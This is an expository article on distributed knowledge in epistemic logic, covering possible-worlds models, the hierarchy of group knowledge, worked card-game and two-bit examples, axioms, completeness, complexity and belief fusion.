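# Distributed knowledge: facts that a group holds and no single member knows

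## Individual and group knowledge

A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact follows from its members' combined information, whether or not any one of them knows it. The concept belongs to epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with reasoning about knowledge, and applies to committees, companies and computer networks. The textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) introduces it with an example. Alice knows that Bob loves one of two women, Carol or Susan. Charlie knows only that Bob doesn't love Carol. Neither knows that Bob is in love with Susan, but it follows from what they know together, so they have distributed knowledge of it.

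### Possible worlds

Epistemic logic begins with a single agent, whose information rules out some possible worlds and leaves others open. A possible world is a complete way things might be. The agent knows a statement φ when φ is true in every world left open. Logicians write "agent i knows φ" as K_i φ. Someone walking through San Francisco in sunshine, with no news from London, leaves open some worlds where London is sunny and some where it is raining. San Francisco is sunny in all of them, so the walker knows the weather there but not in London. A reliable report of sun in London would rule out the rainy worlds. The fewer worlds an agent leaves open, the more the agent knows. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) traces this approach to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka.

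Three worlds are enough for the gossip: Bob loves Carol, Bob loves Susan, or Bob loves neither. Alice leaves open the Carol world and the Susan world. Charlie leaves open the Susan world and the world where Bob loves neither. Each of them therefore still has a world in play where Bob does not love Susan, which is why neither knows that he does. But Charlie can rule out the Carol world and Alice can rule out the "neither" world, and only the Susan world survives both of them. A group G has distributed knowledge of φ, written D_G φ, when φ is true in every world that no member of G can rule out. (In set terms, one takes the intersection of the members' open worlds.)

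An agent leaves open the worlds it cannot tell apart from the actual one. An indistinguishability relation, written ~i, links two worlds when agent i has the same information in both. *A Model for Knowledge*, the second chapter of the textbook, illustrates this with a deck of three cards, A, B and C. Two players take one card each and the third lies face down, so there are six possible deals. If player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B, player 1 cannot tell this deal from the one where player 2 holds C, and player 2 cannot tell it from the one where player 1 holds C. Only one deal fits both players' information, so they have distributed knowledge of the whole deal, including the face-down card.

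In every model of this kind, as in the card game, an agent can never rule out the actual world, because it always looks the same as itself, so nobody can know a falsehood. Philosophers usually distinguish knowledge from belief by this property. The model must also include worlds that an agent has ruled out. Player 1, looking at card A, knows that he does not hold B. But he thinks player 2 may hold C, and if so, player 2 must consider it possible that player 1 holds B. Without the world where player 1 holds B and player 2 holds C, the model could not describe what player 1 knows about player 2's knowledge.

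### Four ways for a group to know something

Once there are several agents, "the group knows φ" could mean several things. The computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arranged the main candidates in a hierarchy:

- **Distributed knowledge (D_G φ):** someone who knew everything that each member of G knows would know φ.
- **Someone knows (S_G φ):** at least one member of G knows φ.
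- **Everyone knows (E_G φ):** each member of G knows φ.
- **Common knowledge (C_G φ):** everyone in G knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Leaving out the subscript for the group, the states stand in this order:

C φ ⇒ E φ ⇒ S φ ⇒ D φ ⇒ φ

Each arrow means that the state on its left guarantees the state on its right. The reverse does not hold in general for any of the arrows.

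A statement can be true without being distributed knowledge. Perhaps Susan loves Bob back, but Alice and Charlie know nothing that bears on it, so they could not find out by combining what they know. Distributed knowledge, however, is always true. It consists of whatever is true in every world that no member can rule out, and the actual world is one of these.

The gossip example shows that a group can have distributed knowledge of a fact that no member knows. If one member does know a fact φ, the group automatically has distributed knowledge of it, because when Charlie's information excludes every world where φ is false, adding Alice's can only exclude more. "Someone knows" is also different from "everyone knows". Charlie knows that Bob does not love Carol, but Alice does not know this. The difference matters wherever each member has to act. For example, a road is not made safe by one driver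 knowing that red means stop.

The difference between "everyone knows" and common knowledge is harder to see. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of Ann, who emails Bob to set a date for dinner. Once Bob reads the email, both of them know the date, and Bob knows that Ann knows it, but Ann doesn't know whether he has read it. If Bob replies and Ann reads the reply, she knows that he knows, but Bob can't tell whether she has read it. Each further message adds one layer of knowledge about what the other knows, but the next layer is still missing. A telephone call would give them all the layers at once. Halpern and Moses proved that no exchange of messages can produce common knowledge when communication may fail.

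The muddy children puzzle is the usual example of how those extra layers can matter. Some children in a group have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not his or her own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child knows that his or her own forehead is muddy. The children are truthful, reason perfectly and answer at the same time. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only muddy ones. Both say no to the first question, since each sees mud on the other. Alice then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes. He said no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes to the second question.

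The father told Alice and Bob only what they could already see, but if he had kept quiet, the children would have kept answering no forever. Alice's argument depends on Bob knowing that at least one child is muddy. Before the father spoke, she could not be sure Bob knew this, because if her own forehead was clean, Bob saw only clean foreheads. With k muddy children, k − 1 layers of "everyone knows that everyone knows" exist before the announcement, but solving the puzzle requires k. The public announcement provides every layer, whereas telling each child the same thing privately would not have helped.

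These distinctions depend on how the group stores its information. Halpern and Moses remark that if a set of processors all work from one common memory, and what they know is what that memory contains, the four levels become the same. Any fact that one processor can get from the memory is available to all of them, and they all know this. If each processor instead has its own memory and they are connected by a network, every level is distinct. A group can then perform some tasks at one level but not at any lower one, as in the muddy children puzzle.

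Halpern and Moses illustrate distributed knowledge, the bottom level of their hierarchy, with deadlock, an example that already appears in Moses's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1986). In the simplest deadlock, several processes wait for one another in a circle, and none has information about the whole circle. The system has distributed knowledge that it is stuck, but no process knows it. A detection algorithm gathers enough local information for at least one process to know. Halpern and Moses call this step fact discovery, and they call it fact publication when a group turns something into common knowledge. Organisations do both, and the two are easy to confuse. A memo to all staff can publish a fact that the head office already knows, but it does not help anyone discover a fact whose parts are spread across three departments.

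### The fool and the wise man

Distributed knowledge is the weakest state in the hierarchy and covers the most facts, because it requires very little of any member. Common knowledge requires much more of every member, so it covers few facts. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described common knowledge as what "any fool" knows, such as the meaning of a red light among drivers. Fagin and colleagues contrast the fool with the "wise man", who has complete knowledge of what each member knows and can draw the consequences. The wise man knows everything the fool knows. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) treats the two figures as limits on what a group can know, with common knowledge as the minimum and distributed knowledge as the maximum.

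The definition does not require that the wise man exists or that the members have ever spoken to one another. It concerns only the information that the members have now, before anyone says anything. This is easy to miss because informal descriptions usually mention conversation. Fagin and colleagues write that the members could deduce the fact "by pooling their knowledge together". Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, object that such wording gives the impression that the notion concerns communication within the group. In line with the formal definition, *Comparing Knowledge* (2025) describes distributed knowledge as a potential attitude of the group, which captures knowledge implicit in it.

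### Origin of the idea and its name

The idea of distributed knowledge is older than the logic that formalizes it. In *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge*, Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois (2026) trace the idea to sociology, economics and philosophy, and mention other names for it, including the information scientist Don Swanson's "undiscovered public knowledge". The economist Friedrich Hayek discussed it informally in 1945.

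The philosopher Risto Hilpinen gave a more formal treatment in *Remarks on Personal and Impersonal Knowledge* (1977). He started from a remark by Bernard Williams that "if p is known, then somebody must surely know it". Williams thought that this apparent platitude had strongly counter-intuitive consequences, and the example of Alice and Charlie makes it look doubtful. What Alice knows and what Charlie knows together imply that Bob loves Susan. If all knowledge must be somebody's, that conclusion is unknown even though the facts that imply it are known. Hilpinen used the term "impersonal knowledge" for knowledge that need not belong to any one person.

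In a footnote that deserves more attention, Hilpinen also limits impersonal knowledge to what follows by deduction from what the members jointly know. Their combined evidence may also make a conclusion likely, but on his account such an inductive conclusion is not known until someone draws it. The later definition has the same restriction. Suppose that Alice had merely seen Bob blush at Susan's name and Charlie had merely seen him avoid Carol. Together they would have good grounds for a guess but no distributed knowledge, because what each of them knows would still allow that Bob loves Carol. Much of what organisations overlook probably consists of scattered hints that add up to a strong suspicion, which the definition, strictly speaking, does not cover.

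Halpern and Moses developed the idea independently while studying networks of computers, and called it "implicit knowledge" in a 1984 conference paper. Moses's thesis still uses that name, with the symbol I_G instead of D_G. By the 1990 journal version they had changed the name to "distributed knowledge", which Jan Pachl suggested, because other papers were already using "implicit knowledge" in a different sense. The 1995 textbook made the new term familiar, but its notes credited Halpern and Moses with introducing the idea. The first chapter of the 2003 paperback corrects this, giving Hayek and Hilpinen priority and crediting Halpern and Moses with having "rediscovered and popularized" the idea.

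### Implication and access

A group has distributed knowledge of a fact when the different pieces of information its members hold together imply that fact. The definition does not require that anyone be able to work out the fact or act on it.

Even a single agent can know a fact, in this logic's sense, without being able to act on it. An outside observer ascribes knowledge to an agent based on the information the agent has. The agent doesn't have to work the fact out or be able to answer questions about it, which is why Fagin and colleagues can speak of what a wire in a computer knows. *A Model for Knowledge* acknowledges that this definition has an awkward consequence. A muddy child who is not very bright may have all the information he needs and still fail to realise that he is muddy. By the definition he knows it, but he can't say yes to his father because he would first have to work it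 out.

Members of a group must also bring together what they know before anyone can draw the conclusion, and that depends on what they know about one another. In the three-world version of the gossip, Alice can tell that Charlie knows whether Bob loves Carol, so she could ask him. If we add worlds in which Charlie has heard nothing about Bob, and Alice cannot tell these from the actual one, the two of them still have distributed knowledge that Bob loves Susan. But Alice no longer has any particular reason to ask Charlie, and Charlie may not suspect that what he knows is useful to anyone.

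*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), a paper on groups of artificial agents that draws on the psychology of human groups, distinguishes between the information a group holds and the information it can use: "distributed possession is not yet collective availability". What a group's information implies can be proved once each member's knowledge is specified. Whether anyone can access that information also depends on who talks to whom, what they think is worth mentioning, and how much time and effort communication takes. Studying these factors requires experiments and records of actual organisations as well as proofs.

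## The formal definition and its logic

Defining distributed knowledge formally requires a model that determines which statements about knowledge are true in each possible world. Fagin and colleagues build the model from a set of worlds, a list of the basic facts that hold in each world, and an indistinguishability relation ~i for each agent i, which links worlds that i cannot tell apart. They require ~i to be an equivalence relation, which means that every world is linked to itself, links run in both directions, and if i cannot tell s from t and cannot tell t from u, then i cannot tell s from u. A relation based on an agent's information always has these properties because it links two worlds exactly when the agent has the same information in both.

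Individual knowledge is then a condition on links:

> K_i φ is true at s if and only if φ is true at every world t with s ~i t.

For distributed knowledge, the only links that count are those that every member of the group has. In set terms, they form the intersection of the members' relations:

> D_G φ is true at s if and only if φ is true at every world t such that s ~i t for all i in G.

Intersecting the members' links pools their information because a link joins two worlds that an agent cannot tell apart. If Alice can tell s from t and Charlie can't, the two of them together can, so the intersection has no link between s and t. As more people join the group, more links disappear, fewer worlds remain possible, and more statements are true in all of them.

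The other group notions use the same links differently. "Everyone knows φ" requires φ to be true in every world that at least one member leaves open, so it takes the union of the links. Common knowledge requires φ to be true in every world reachable by following any members' links for any number of steps. The operators can also be nested. For example, K_3 ¬D_{1,2} φ means that agent 3 knows that agents 1 and 2 do not have distributed knowledge of φ. An auditor might know this about two departments.

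### The card game in full

The three-card game is small enough to check case by case. (A,B) denotes the deal in which player 1 holds A, player 2 holds B, and C lies face down. There are six deals, and each player considers two of them possible.

| Actual deal | Player 1 leaves open | Player 2 leaves open | Both leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,B) | (A,B), (A,C) | (A,B), (C,B) | (A,B) |
| (A,C) | (A,C), (A,B) | (A,C), (B,C) | (A,C) |
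| (B,A) | (B,A), (B,C) | (B,A), (C,A) | (B,A) |
| (B,C) | (B,C), (B,A) | (B,C), (A,C) | (B,C) |
| (C,A) | (C,A), (C,B) | (C,A), (B,A) | (C,A) |
| (C,B) | (C,B), (C,A) | (C,B), (A,B) | (C,B) |

At (A,B), the intersection contains only (A,B) itself, which is why the players have distributed knowledge of the whole deal.

The same happens in every other row. Whatever the deal is, the players have distributed knowledge of it, so it is common knowledge between them that they do. Neither knows the other's card, but both know that they could work out the whole deal by comparing hands.

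The links also show how little common knowledge the players have. Starting at (A,B), player 1's link leads to (A,C), player 2's link leads from there to (B,C), and alternating between the players gives (B,A), (C,A), (C,B) and then (A,B) again. The six deals form a ring, so each can be reached from any other. The players therefore have common knowledge only of what is true in all six deals, such as the fact that they hold different cards.

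### Joins and meets

Game theorists and economists usually describe the same models with partitions, following the economist Robert Aumann, who introduced this approach in 1976. A partition divides the worlds into cells, and an agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a cell. Player 1's partition of the card game has three cells, one for each card he might hold:

> {(A,B), (A,C)}  {(B,A), (B,C)}  {(C,A), (C,B)}

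Player 2's partition also has three cells, but groups the deals by her own card:

> {(B,A), (C,A)}  {(A,B), (C,B)}  {(A,C), (B,C)}

One partition is finer than another if each of its cells lies inside a cell of the other, so a finer partition means more information. The join of two partitions is the coarsest partition that is finer than both, and its cells are the overlaps between the cells of the two. The meet is the finest partition that is coarser than both, and it results from merging overlapping cells until none overlap. Fagin and colleagues state that the join of the members' partitions gives their distributed knowledge and the meet gives their common knowledge. The group has either kind of knowledge of a fact if the fact holds throughout the cell of the corresponding partition that contains the actual world. In the card game, the join has six cells with one deal in each, and the meet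 has a single cell containing all six deals.

With the meet, we can check whether a fact is common knowledge by seeing whether it holds in every world in a single set, instead of working through infinitely many layers of "everyone knows that everyone knows".

Some authors swap the names "meet" and "join", though the mathematics is the same. *Logic of (Common or Distributed) Knowledge* (2025) calls distributed knowledge the meet and common knowledge the join, because it orders relations instead of partitions, and the intersection of the members' relations is the largest relation contained in all of them. The paper uses this order to extend the logic to more complex kinds of group knowledge. The two operations can be applied one after the other, so one can ask, for instance, what would be common knowledge between two departments if each first pooled its own staff's information.

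### Is it the union of what the members know?

Distributed knowledge includes whatever follows from the members' combined knowledge, so it can contain more than the union of what they know. Suppose Alice knows that Bob loves Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob does not love Carol. The union contains both of these facts but not "Bob loves Susan", which follows from them but which neither Alice nor Charlie knows. Because the union contains only what at least one member knows, it describes "someone knows", the next level up in the hierarchy.

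A group's distributed knowledge includes at least everything that follows logically from its members' combined knowledge. *Pointwise intersection in neighbourhood modal logic* (2018) describes it as what a third agent would know after combining the members' knowledge and closing the result under logical consequence.

This improved version never counts too much as distributed knowledge, which is guaranteed by a pooling rule in *Completeness and Complexity*, the third chapter of the textbook. Under this rule, if ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on together imply φ, and each member of the group knows one of these statements, then the group has distributed knowledge of φ. But the improved version can miss some distributed knowledge, because a member's information may exclude a world that no statement the member knows can exclude. The definition with intersections works directly on worlds, so it also counts information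 that the language cannot express.

### The axioms

An intersection of equivalence relations is itself an equivalence relation. For logical purposes, a group therefore behaves like one more agent with a relation of its own, and D_G obeys all the laws that K_i obeys. Logicians call this set of laws S5:

- If D_G φ and D_G (φ ⇒ ψ), then D_G ψ.
- If D_G φ, then φ.
- If D_G φ, then D_G D_G φ.
- If not D_G φ, then D_G ¬D_G φ.
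- If φ is a theorem, then so is D_G φ.

Two further axioms connect groups with their members and with larger groups:

- D_{i} φ holds exactly when K_i φ holds.
- If D_G φ and every member of G belongs to H, then D_H φ.

The pooling rule for the gossip can be proved from these axioms. Alice knows that Bob loves Carol or Susan, so the group of Alice alone has distributed knowledge of this, and so does the larger group of Alice and Charlie. Charlie knows that Bob does not love Carol, so by the same argument he and Alice have distributed knowledge of that too. Together these two facts imply that Bob loves Susan, so by the first law in the list, Alice and Charlie have distributed knowledge that he does.

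Enlarging a group can add to its distributed knowledge but cannot take anything away. Common knowledge can shrink but not grow when a group is enlarged, because anything that is common knowledge in a group is also common knowledge in every part of it. For example, a newcomer may bring a useful fact but not know something that was common knowledge among the others.

The fourth law, negative introspection, implies that if the combined information in a hospital's departments does not establish what made a patient ill, then the departments have distributed knowledge that it doesn't. Someone with all of this information would know that they needed to run more tests.

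How plausible the laws are for a group depends on how plausible they are for its members. *Completeness and Complexity* gives the example of Fred, whose wife Harriet has told him that she is visiting her friend Alice. Fred has forgotten this, and considers it possible that she said she was visiting her brother Bob. She has just quarrelled with Bob, so Fred would have remembered if she had said that. In that world he would therefore rule out the actual one, so his link runs from the actual world to that world but not back. Negative introspection can fail for people like Fred, and it can then fail for a group that includes them. Forgetting is common in organisations, so S5 suits an idealised group, or a set of computers with reliable memories, better than a typical office.

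### Why the axioms are complete

The axioms are sound, meaning that everything one can prove from them is true in every world of every model. They are also complete, so every statement that is true in all those worlds can be proved from them. Soundness is easy to check, but completeness is harder to prove because of the intersection. Halpern and Moses had the idea for the completeness proof, and others published it in full in 1992.

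To show that a statement without a proof is not always true, one has to construct a model in which it is false at some world. The standard method uses maximal consistent sets. Such a set describes a world completely, because it contains either each statement in the language or its negation, and one cannot derive a contradiction from it. The canonical model has one world for each of these sets. For each agent i, a link runs from V to W if W contains p whenever V contains "i knows p". A statement is then true at a world exactly when the corresponding set contains it. A statement without a proof is missing from at least one set, so it is false at the corresponding world.

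To include distributed knowledge, one first treats each group as an additional agent. The group G gets a link from V to W if W contains every statement φ for which V contains "φ is distributed knowledge in G". With these links, each statement is again true at exactly the sets that contain it. But the definition requires a group's links to be the ones that all its members share.

Half of the necessary match follows from the axioms. Whatever Alice or Charlie knows is distributed knowledge for the two of them, so if the group has a link from V to W, Alice and Charlie each have one too. The reverse can fail when their distributed knowledge goes beyond the logical consequences of what each knows, the same gap as in the improved union. W might then contain everything Alice knows at V and everything Charlie knows at V, but lack something that is distributed knowledge for them at V. Both would have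 a link to W while the group had none, and the definition would wrongly count W as open.

The solution is to build a new model that copies worlds, replacing W with one copy for Alice's link and another for Charlie's. Both copies have the same basic facts as W and link to copies of the same worlds, so exactly the same statements are true in them. But Alice and Charlie no longer share a link to either copy. If the group had a link from V to W, the new model also has a third copy, to which both Alice and Charlie have links.

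Murai, Liu and Sano (2026) explain in *Analytic Cut in Epistemic Logics with Distributed Knowledge* how to do this for the whole model at once. Each world in the new model is a path through the old one, and each step is labelled with the group whose link it follows. An agent can take a step only if the group on its label includes that agent. The paths form a tree, so there is only one route between any two points. If Alice and Charlie can both get from one point to another, they must take the same route, so every label along it includes both of them. The links they share are therefore exactly the links of the group.

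Copying changes no statement's truth value, so no statement in this language can distinguish a group whose links are all the links its members share from one whose links are only some of them. Some facts about intersections therefore cannot be expressed in the language, but the axioms capture all those that can.

### Complexity and recent results

Adding distributed knowledge makes reasoning about knowledge no harder, at least by the usual measure, which is the difficulty of deciding whether a statement could be true somewhere in some model. According to *Completeness and Complexity*, this problem, called satisfiability, is PSPACE-complete for S5 with two or more agents. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input. The problem remains PSPACE-complete when distributed knowledge is added. Adding common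 knowledge makes it EXPTIME-complete, so no method can solve it in polynomial time.

Checking whether a group has distributed knowledge in a given model is easier, taking time polynomial in the size of the model. But models can be very large. The muddy children puzzle has 2ⁿ worlds for n children, which is more than a billion for thirty children. Neither measure includes communication between members, because whoever does the checking already has a full description of what every member knows.

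Many logics have a system of rules in which no proof needs a cut, which is a detour through an intermediate statement. In recent work, Murai and colleagues show that their rules for S5 with distributed knowledge do need cuts. More surprisingly, so do their rules for two logics of belief that don't need cuts in the single-agent case. Their example is the statement that either Alice knows that she does not know p, or she and Charlie have distributed knowledge of p. The natural proof has two cases. If Alice knows p, she and Charlie have distributed knowledge of it, and if she doesn't, she knows that she doesn't. The intermediate statement here is "Alice knows p", which is already part of the statement to be proved. Murai and colleagues prove that cuts of this kind are always enough, so a search for a proof need not consider any others.

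In *Uniform Interpolation in Distributed Knowledge Modal Logics*, Wang and Fang (2026) prove for six logics, including S5, that one can replace any statement with another that never mentions a given topic but has all the same consequences for everything else. This property, called uniform interpolation, is useful for hiding information, and it fails for some logics with common knowledge. The replacement may be more complicated than the original. In S5, if the original nests knowledge operators k + 1 deep, the replacement may nest them 2k + 1 deep.

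Other researchers have changed the underlying notion of knowledge. Balbiani (2025), in *Intuitionistic modal logics*, proves completeness for several systems based on intuitionistic logic, including some in which knowing a statement means having verified it. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, define what a group knows how to do, assuming that a group can achieve more than its individual members can jointly do. Their axioms and completeness proof closely resemble those for distributed knowledge.

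### When the members can be wrong

All of this assumes that nobody excludes the actual world, but people with false beliefs can exclude it. In another example from *Completeness and Complexity*, Fred refuses to consider it possible that his son Harry takes drugs. If Harry does take them, Fred has excluded the actual world. Logicians who model belief therefore drop the requirement that every world has a link to itself. They usually require instead that each agent leaves at least one world open, so that nobody's beliefs are contradictory.

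A group can fail this weaker requirement even when each member meets it. Suppose Fred is sure that Harry doesn't take drugs, and Harriet is equally sure that he does. Each has consistent beliefs, but there is no world that both leave open. By definition, the group has distributed belief in whatever is true in every world that both leave open. Since there are no such worlds, this condition holds for every statement. Even though Harriet is right, she and Fred have distributed belief that Harry takes drugs, that he doesn't, and that the moon is made of cheese.

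Murai and colleagues note that the 1995 edition of the textbook contained an axiom ruling out contradictory group beliefs, which made its system for belief unsound. The 2003 edition corrected this by applying the axiom only to individuals. *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion*, in which the agents may be databases, likewise assumes that each agent's beliefs are consistent but allows the combined beliefs to be contradictory.

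One way to avoid the problem is to pool what the members observe instead of what they believe. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) introduces an imaginary agent who sees everything that any member of the group sees and then forms beliefs as an individual would. What the members see is part of the actual situation, so their observations cannot conflict, and the group's beliefs remain consistent. This works only if one can separate what people have seen from what they have concluded, and written reports often mix the two.

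Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) keep the conflicting beliefs but give them weights. Each agent has a belief base, a collection of statements weighted by how strongly the agent holds them. In a group's merged base, each statement's weight is the sum of the weights the members give it. The implausibility of a world is the total weight of the statements that are false there. A group believes φ with strength at least k if φ is true in every world whose implausibility is k or less. Equivalently, φ still follows from the merged base after one removes any set of beliefs with a total weight of k or less.

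The paper's example is a funding committee whose four members all believe that a project is fundable if and only if its idea is innovative and its consortium is strong. Ann believes that the idea is innovative, and Cath believes that it isn't. Bob believes that the consortium is strong, and John believes that it isn't. The paper leaves the weights as variables, but numbers make the example easier to follow. Suppose each member holds the rule with weight 5, and the other beliefs have weights of 3 for Ann, 1 for Cath, 2 for Bob and 4 for John. Worlds that break the rule are implausible enough to ignore here, which leaves four.

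| Idea innovative? | Consortium strong? | Fundable? | Whose belief is false, with its weight | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Cath (1), John (4) | 5 |
| Yes | No | No | Cath (1), Bob (2) | 3 |
| No | Yes | No | Ann (3), John (4) | 7 |
| No | No | No | Ann (3), Bob (2) | 5 |

No world has an implausibility below 3, so the committee's beliefs remain contradictory until it gives up beliefs with a total weight of 3. Lorini and Rozplokhas use this number to measure disagreement within a group. At strength 2 or less, the committee still believes every statement, including that the project is fundable. But it believes with strength 4 that the project is not fundable, because the only fundable world has an implausibility of 5. The contradiction remains, but the strengths show which conclusion has more support.

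The result can be no more reliable than the weights. Lorini and Rozplokhas acknowledge that adding the weights up treats the members as equals who formed their opinions independently. If Cath and John had both relied on the same hostile reviewer, the committee would count that reviewer's doubts twice.

### Perfect reasoners

The definition also idealises the members' ability to reason. It implies that anyone who knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, also knows ψ, and that everyone knows every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. Logicians call this logical omniscience. Fagin and colleagues point out that it follows from the possible-worlds approach itself, whatever properties the links have. If φ and "φ implies ψ" are both true in every world that an agent leaves open, then ψ must be true in all of them.

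Chess shows how strong this assumption is. A position and the rules of the game determine whether White can force a win. Under the assumption, someone who knows both knows the answer, even if no player or computer could work it out. Suppose that Alice can see only the white pieces and Charlie only the black ones, and that both know the rules and whose turn it is. They have distributed knowledge of whether White can force a win. After telling each other where the pieces are, they would both know the whole position, but they might still be unable to work out the answer.

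Fagin and colleagues consider this reasonable if knowing a fact means only that it follows from one's information. In that sense, the muddy child knows that he is muddy even though he fails to work it out. Murai and colleagues similarly read distributed knowledge as what an external observer could know with access to every member's epistemic state. That observer must also reason perfectly.

Other models are more suitable when the effort of reasoning matters. Later chapters of the textbook describe agents who are unaware of some possibilities, who fail to combine different beliefs, or who know only what a given algorithm can compute. Belief bases allow a simpler distinction. In the approach that Lorini and Rozplokhas build on, a group's explicit beliefs are the statements in its merged base, and its implicit beliefs are whatever one could deduce from them. A company that merges two files has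 the explicit beliefs immediately, but someone still has to read the merged file and draw the conclusions.

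## When conversation cannot recover distributed knowledge

By the intersection definition, a group can have distributed knowledge of a fact that does not follow from anything its members know and could say. Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer objected to this in the 1990s in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)*. In their example of what group knowledge ought to be, three computer scientists are working on a proof that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Two have each proved a lemma, and the third has proved that the two lemmas together imply the conjecture, so they could put the proof together if they met at a conference. If no conversation could produce the proof, van der Hoek and colleagues doubt that knowledge of it should be called distributed over the group, or that such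 knowledge would be of any use.

### Full communication

They therefore propose a principle of full communication, which requires whatever is distributed knowledge to follow from statements that individual members know:

> If D_G φ is true at s, then φ follows from the set of all statements that at least one member of G knows at s.

Here φ follows from a set of statements if, in every model, φ is true in every world where all the statements are true. Conversely, by the pooling rule, a group always has distributed knowledge of whatever follows from its members' statements. Some logicians use full communication to define distributed knowledge, so that a group has distributed knowledge of exactly what follows from those statements.

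Van der Hoek and colleagues arrived at this wording after trying many others. They first asked what can be proved about a group from a set of premises, and found 64 ways to make the question precise, depending on where and how a proof may use the premises. In 49 of them, group knowledge follows from the members' knowledge for trivial reasons, and in the other 15 it does not always follow. Suppose the premise is that agent 1 or agent 2 knows p. The group then has distributed knowledge of p, but the premise leaves open which agent knows it. We therefore cannot choose two statements that together imply p and be sure that agent 1 knows the first and agent 2 knows the second. In any particular situation, whoever knows p can say so, so the principle lets the statements vary with the situation.

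The statements must belong to the basic language, which can describe what individuals know but has no operator D for distributed knowledge. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, show that without this restriction the definition would be circular, and that in some models it would not settle what the group knows. Their example has six worlds, three where the statement p is true and three where it is false. In every world, each of the two agents considers at least one world of each kind possible. At a world w where p is true, w is the only world that both agents consider possible.

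If D p is true at w, then it describes only w, because it is false at the other five worlds. The agents can use it to build descriptions of those worlds too, so each can say exactly which worlds he or she leaves open. Together these statements leave only w, so D p is true there, as assumed. If D p is false at w, no statement separates one p-world from another, so neither agent can say anything useful and D p is false at w, as assumed. Both answers are consistent with the definition, so the definition must bar the agents from using D in their conversation.

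### The two-bit model

A model with four worlds is enough to violate full communication. Agent a sees a bit x, agent b sees a bit y, and each bit is 0 or 1. The language has only one atom (basic statement), p, which is true exactly when x = y. For example, a and b could be clerks in different offices who each have a copy of a contract, either version 0 or version 1. The only question on their reporting form is whether the two copies match.

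| Actual bits (x,y) | p | a leaves open | b leaves open | Both leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | True | (0,0), (0,1) | (0,0), (1,0) | (0,0) |
| (0,1) | False | (0,1), (0,0) | (0,1), (1,1) | (0,1) |
| (1,0) | False | (1,0), (1,1) | (1,0), (0,0) | (1,0) |
| (1,1) | True | (1,1), (1,0) | (1,1), (0,1) | (1,1) |

The intersection leaves one world in every row. The agents therefore have distributed knowledge of p when the bits match and of ¬p when they differ.

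But neither agent knows any statement that would help the other. In every row, each of them leaves open one world where p is true and one where it is false, so neither knows whether p is true. More complicated statements don't help either, because every statement in the language has the same truth value at both matching worlds, and the same truth value at both non-matching worlds. This holds for p, and combining statements with "not" and "and" preserves it. Putting K_a in front of a statement ψ also preserves it. If ψ is true in all four worlds, so is K_a ψ. Otherwise ψ is false at both matching worlds or at both non-matching worlds, and since a always leaves open one world of each kind, K_a ψ is false everywhere. The same argument works for b.

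So the agents know only what is true in all four worlds, such as "a does not know whether p". These facts are true at both (0,0) and (0,1), so they cannot imply p. If the four worlds are equally likely, exchanging probabilities would not help either.

Full communication is restored if the language also has an atom for each bit, which is true when that bit is 1. At (0,0), a can then say that x is 0 and b can say that y is 0. Both also know that p is true exactly when x = y, because this holds in all four worlds. These three statements together imply p. For the clerks, adding a box for the version number to the form would be enough.

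Van der Hoek and colleagues used six worlds in their own counterexample. They credit Mark Ryan with noticing that four are enough, but they kept the larger model because every true statement is distributed knowledge in the smaller one, and they did not want to suggest that their argument depends on this. Some approaches exclude the four-world model from the start. *Knowledge and simplicial complexes* (2020), which represents knowledge geometrically, assigns each atom to an agent who always knows whether it is true, but p belongs to neither agent in the two-bit model.

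### Bisimulation

Logicians have a standard way to check that two models are the same as far as the basic language is concerned. A bisimulation matches worlds in one model with worlds in another, subject to three conditions on any matched pair s and t:

- The same atoms are true at s and t.
- For each agent, every world that the agent leaves open at s has a match among those that the agent leaves open at t.
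- For each agent, every world that the agent leaves open at t has a match among those that the agent leaves open at s.

If such a matching exists, every statement of the basic language has the same truth value at s as at t.

Another model has only two worlds, u, where p is true, and v, where p is false, and neither agent can tell them apart. Matching (0,0) and (1,1) with u, and (0,1) and (1,0) with v, gives a bisimulation, because matched worlds agree on the atoms and, in either model, each agent always leaves open one world where p is true and one where it is false. But D p is true at (0,0), where both agents leave open only (0,0) itself, and false at u, where both also leave open v. Bisimulation therefore does not preserve distributed knowledge, though van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that it does preserve common knowledge.

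The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic* uses a pair of bisimilar models to show that one cannot define D in terms of what individuals know. Such a definition would be a statement in the basic language, so it would have the same truth value in both models.

The two-bit model comes from making two copies of u and two of v, then linking a and b to different copies. The copying in the completeness proof leaves distributed knowledge unchanged only because it adds another copy for the group's own links.

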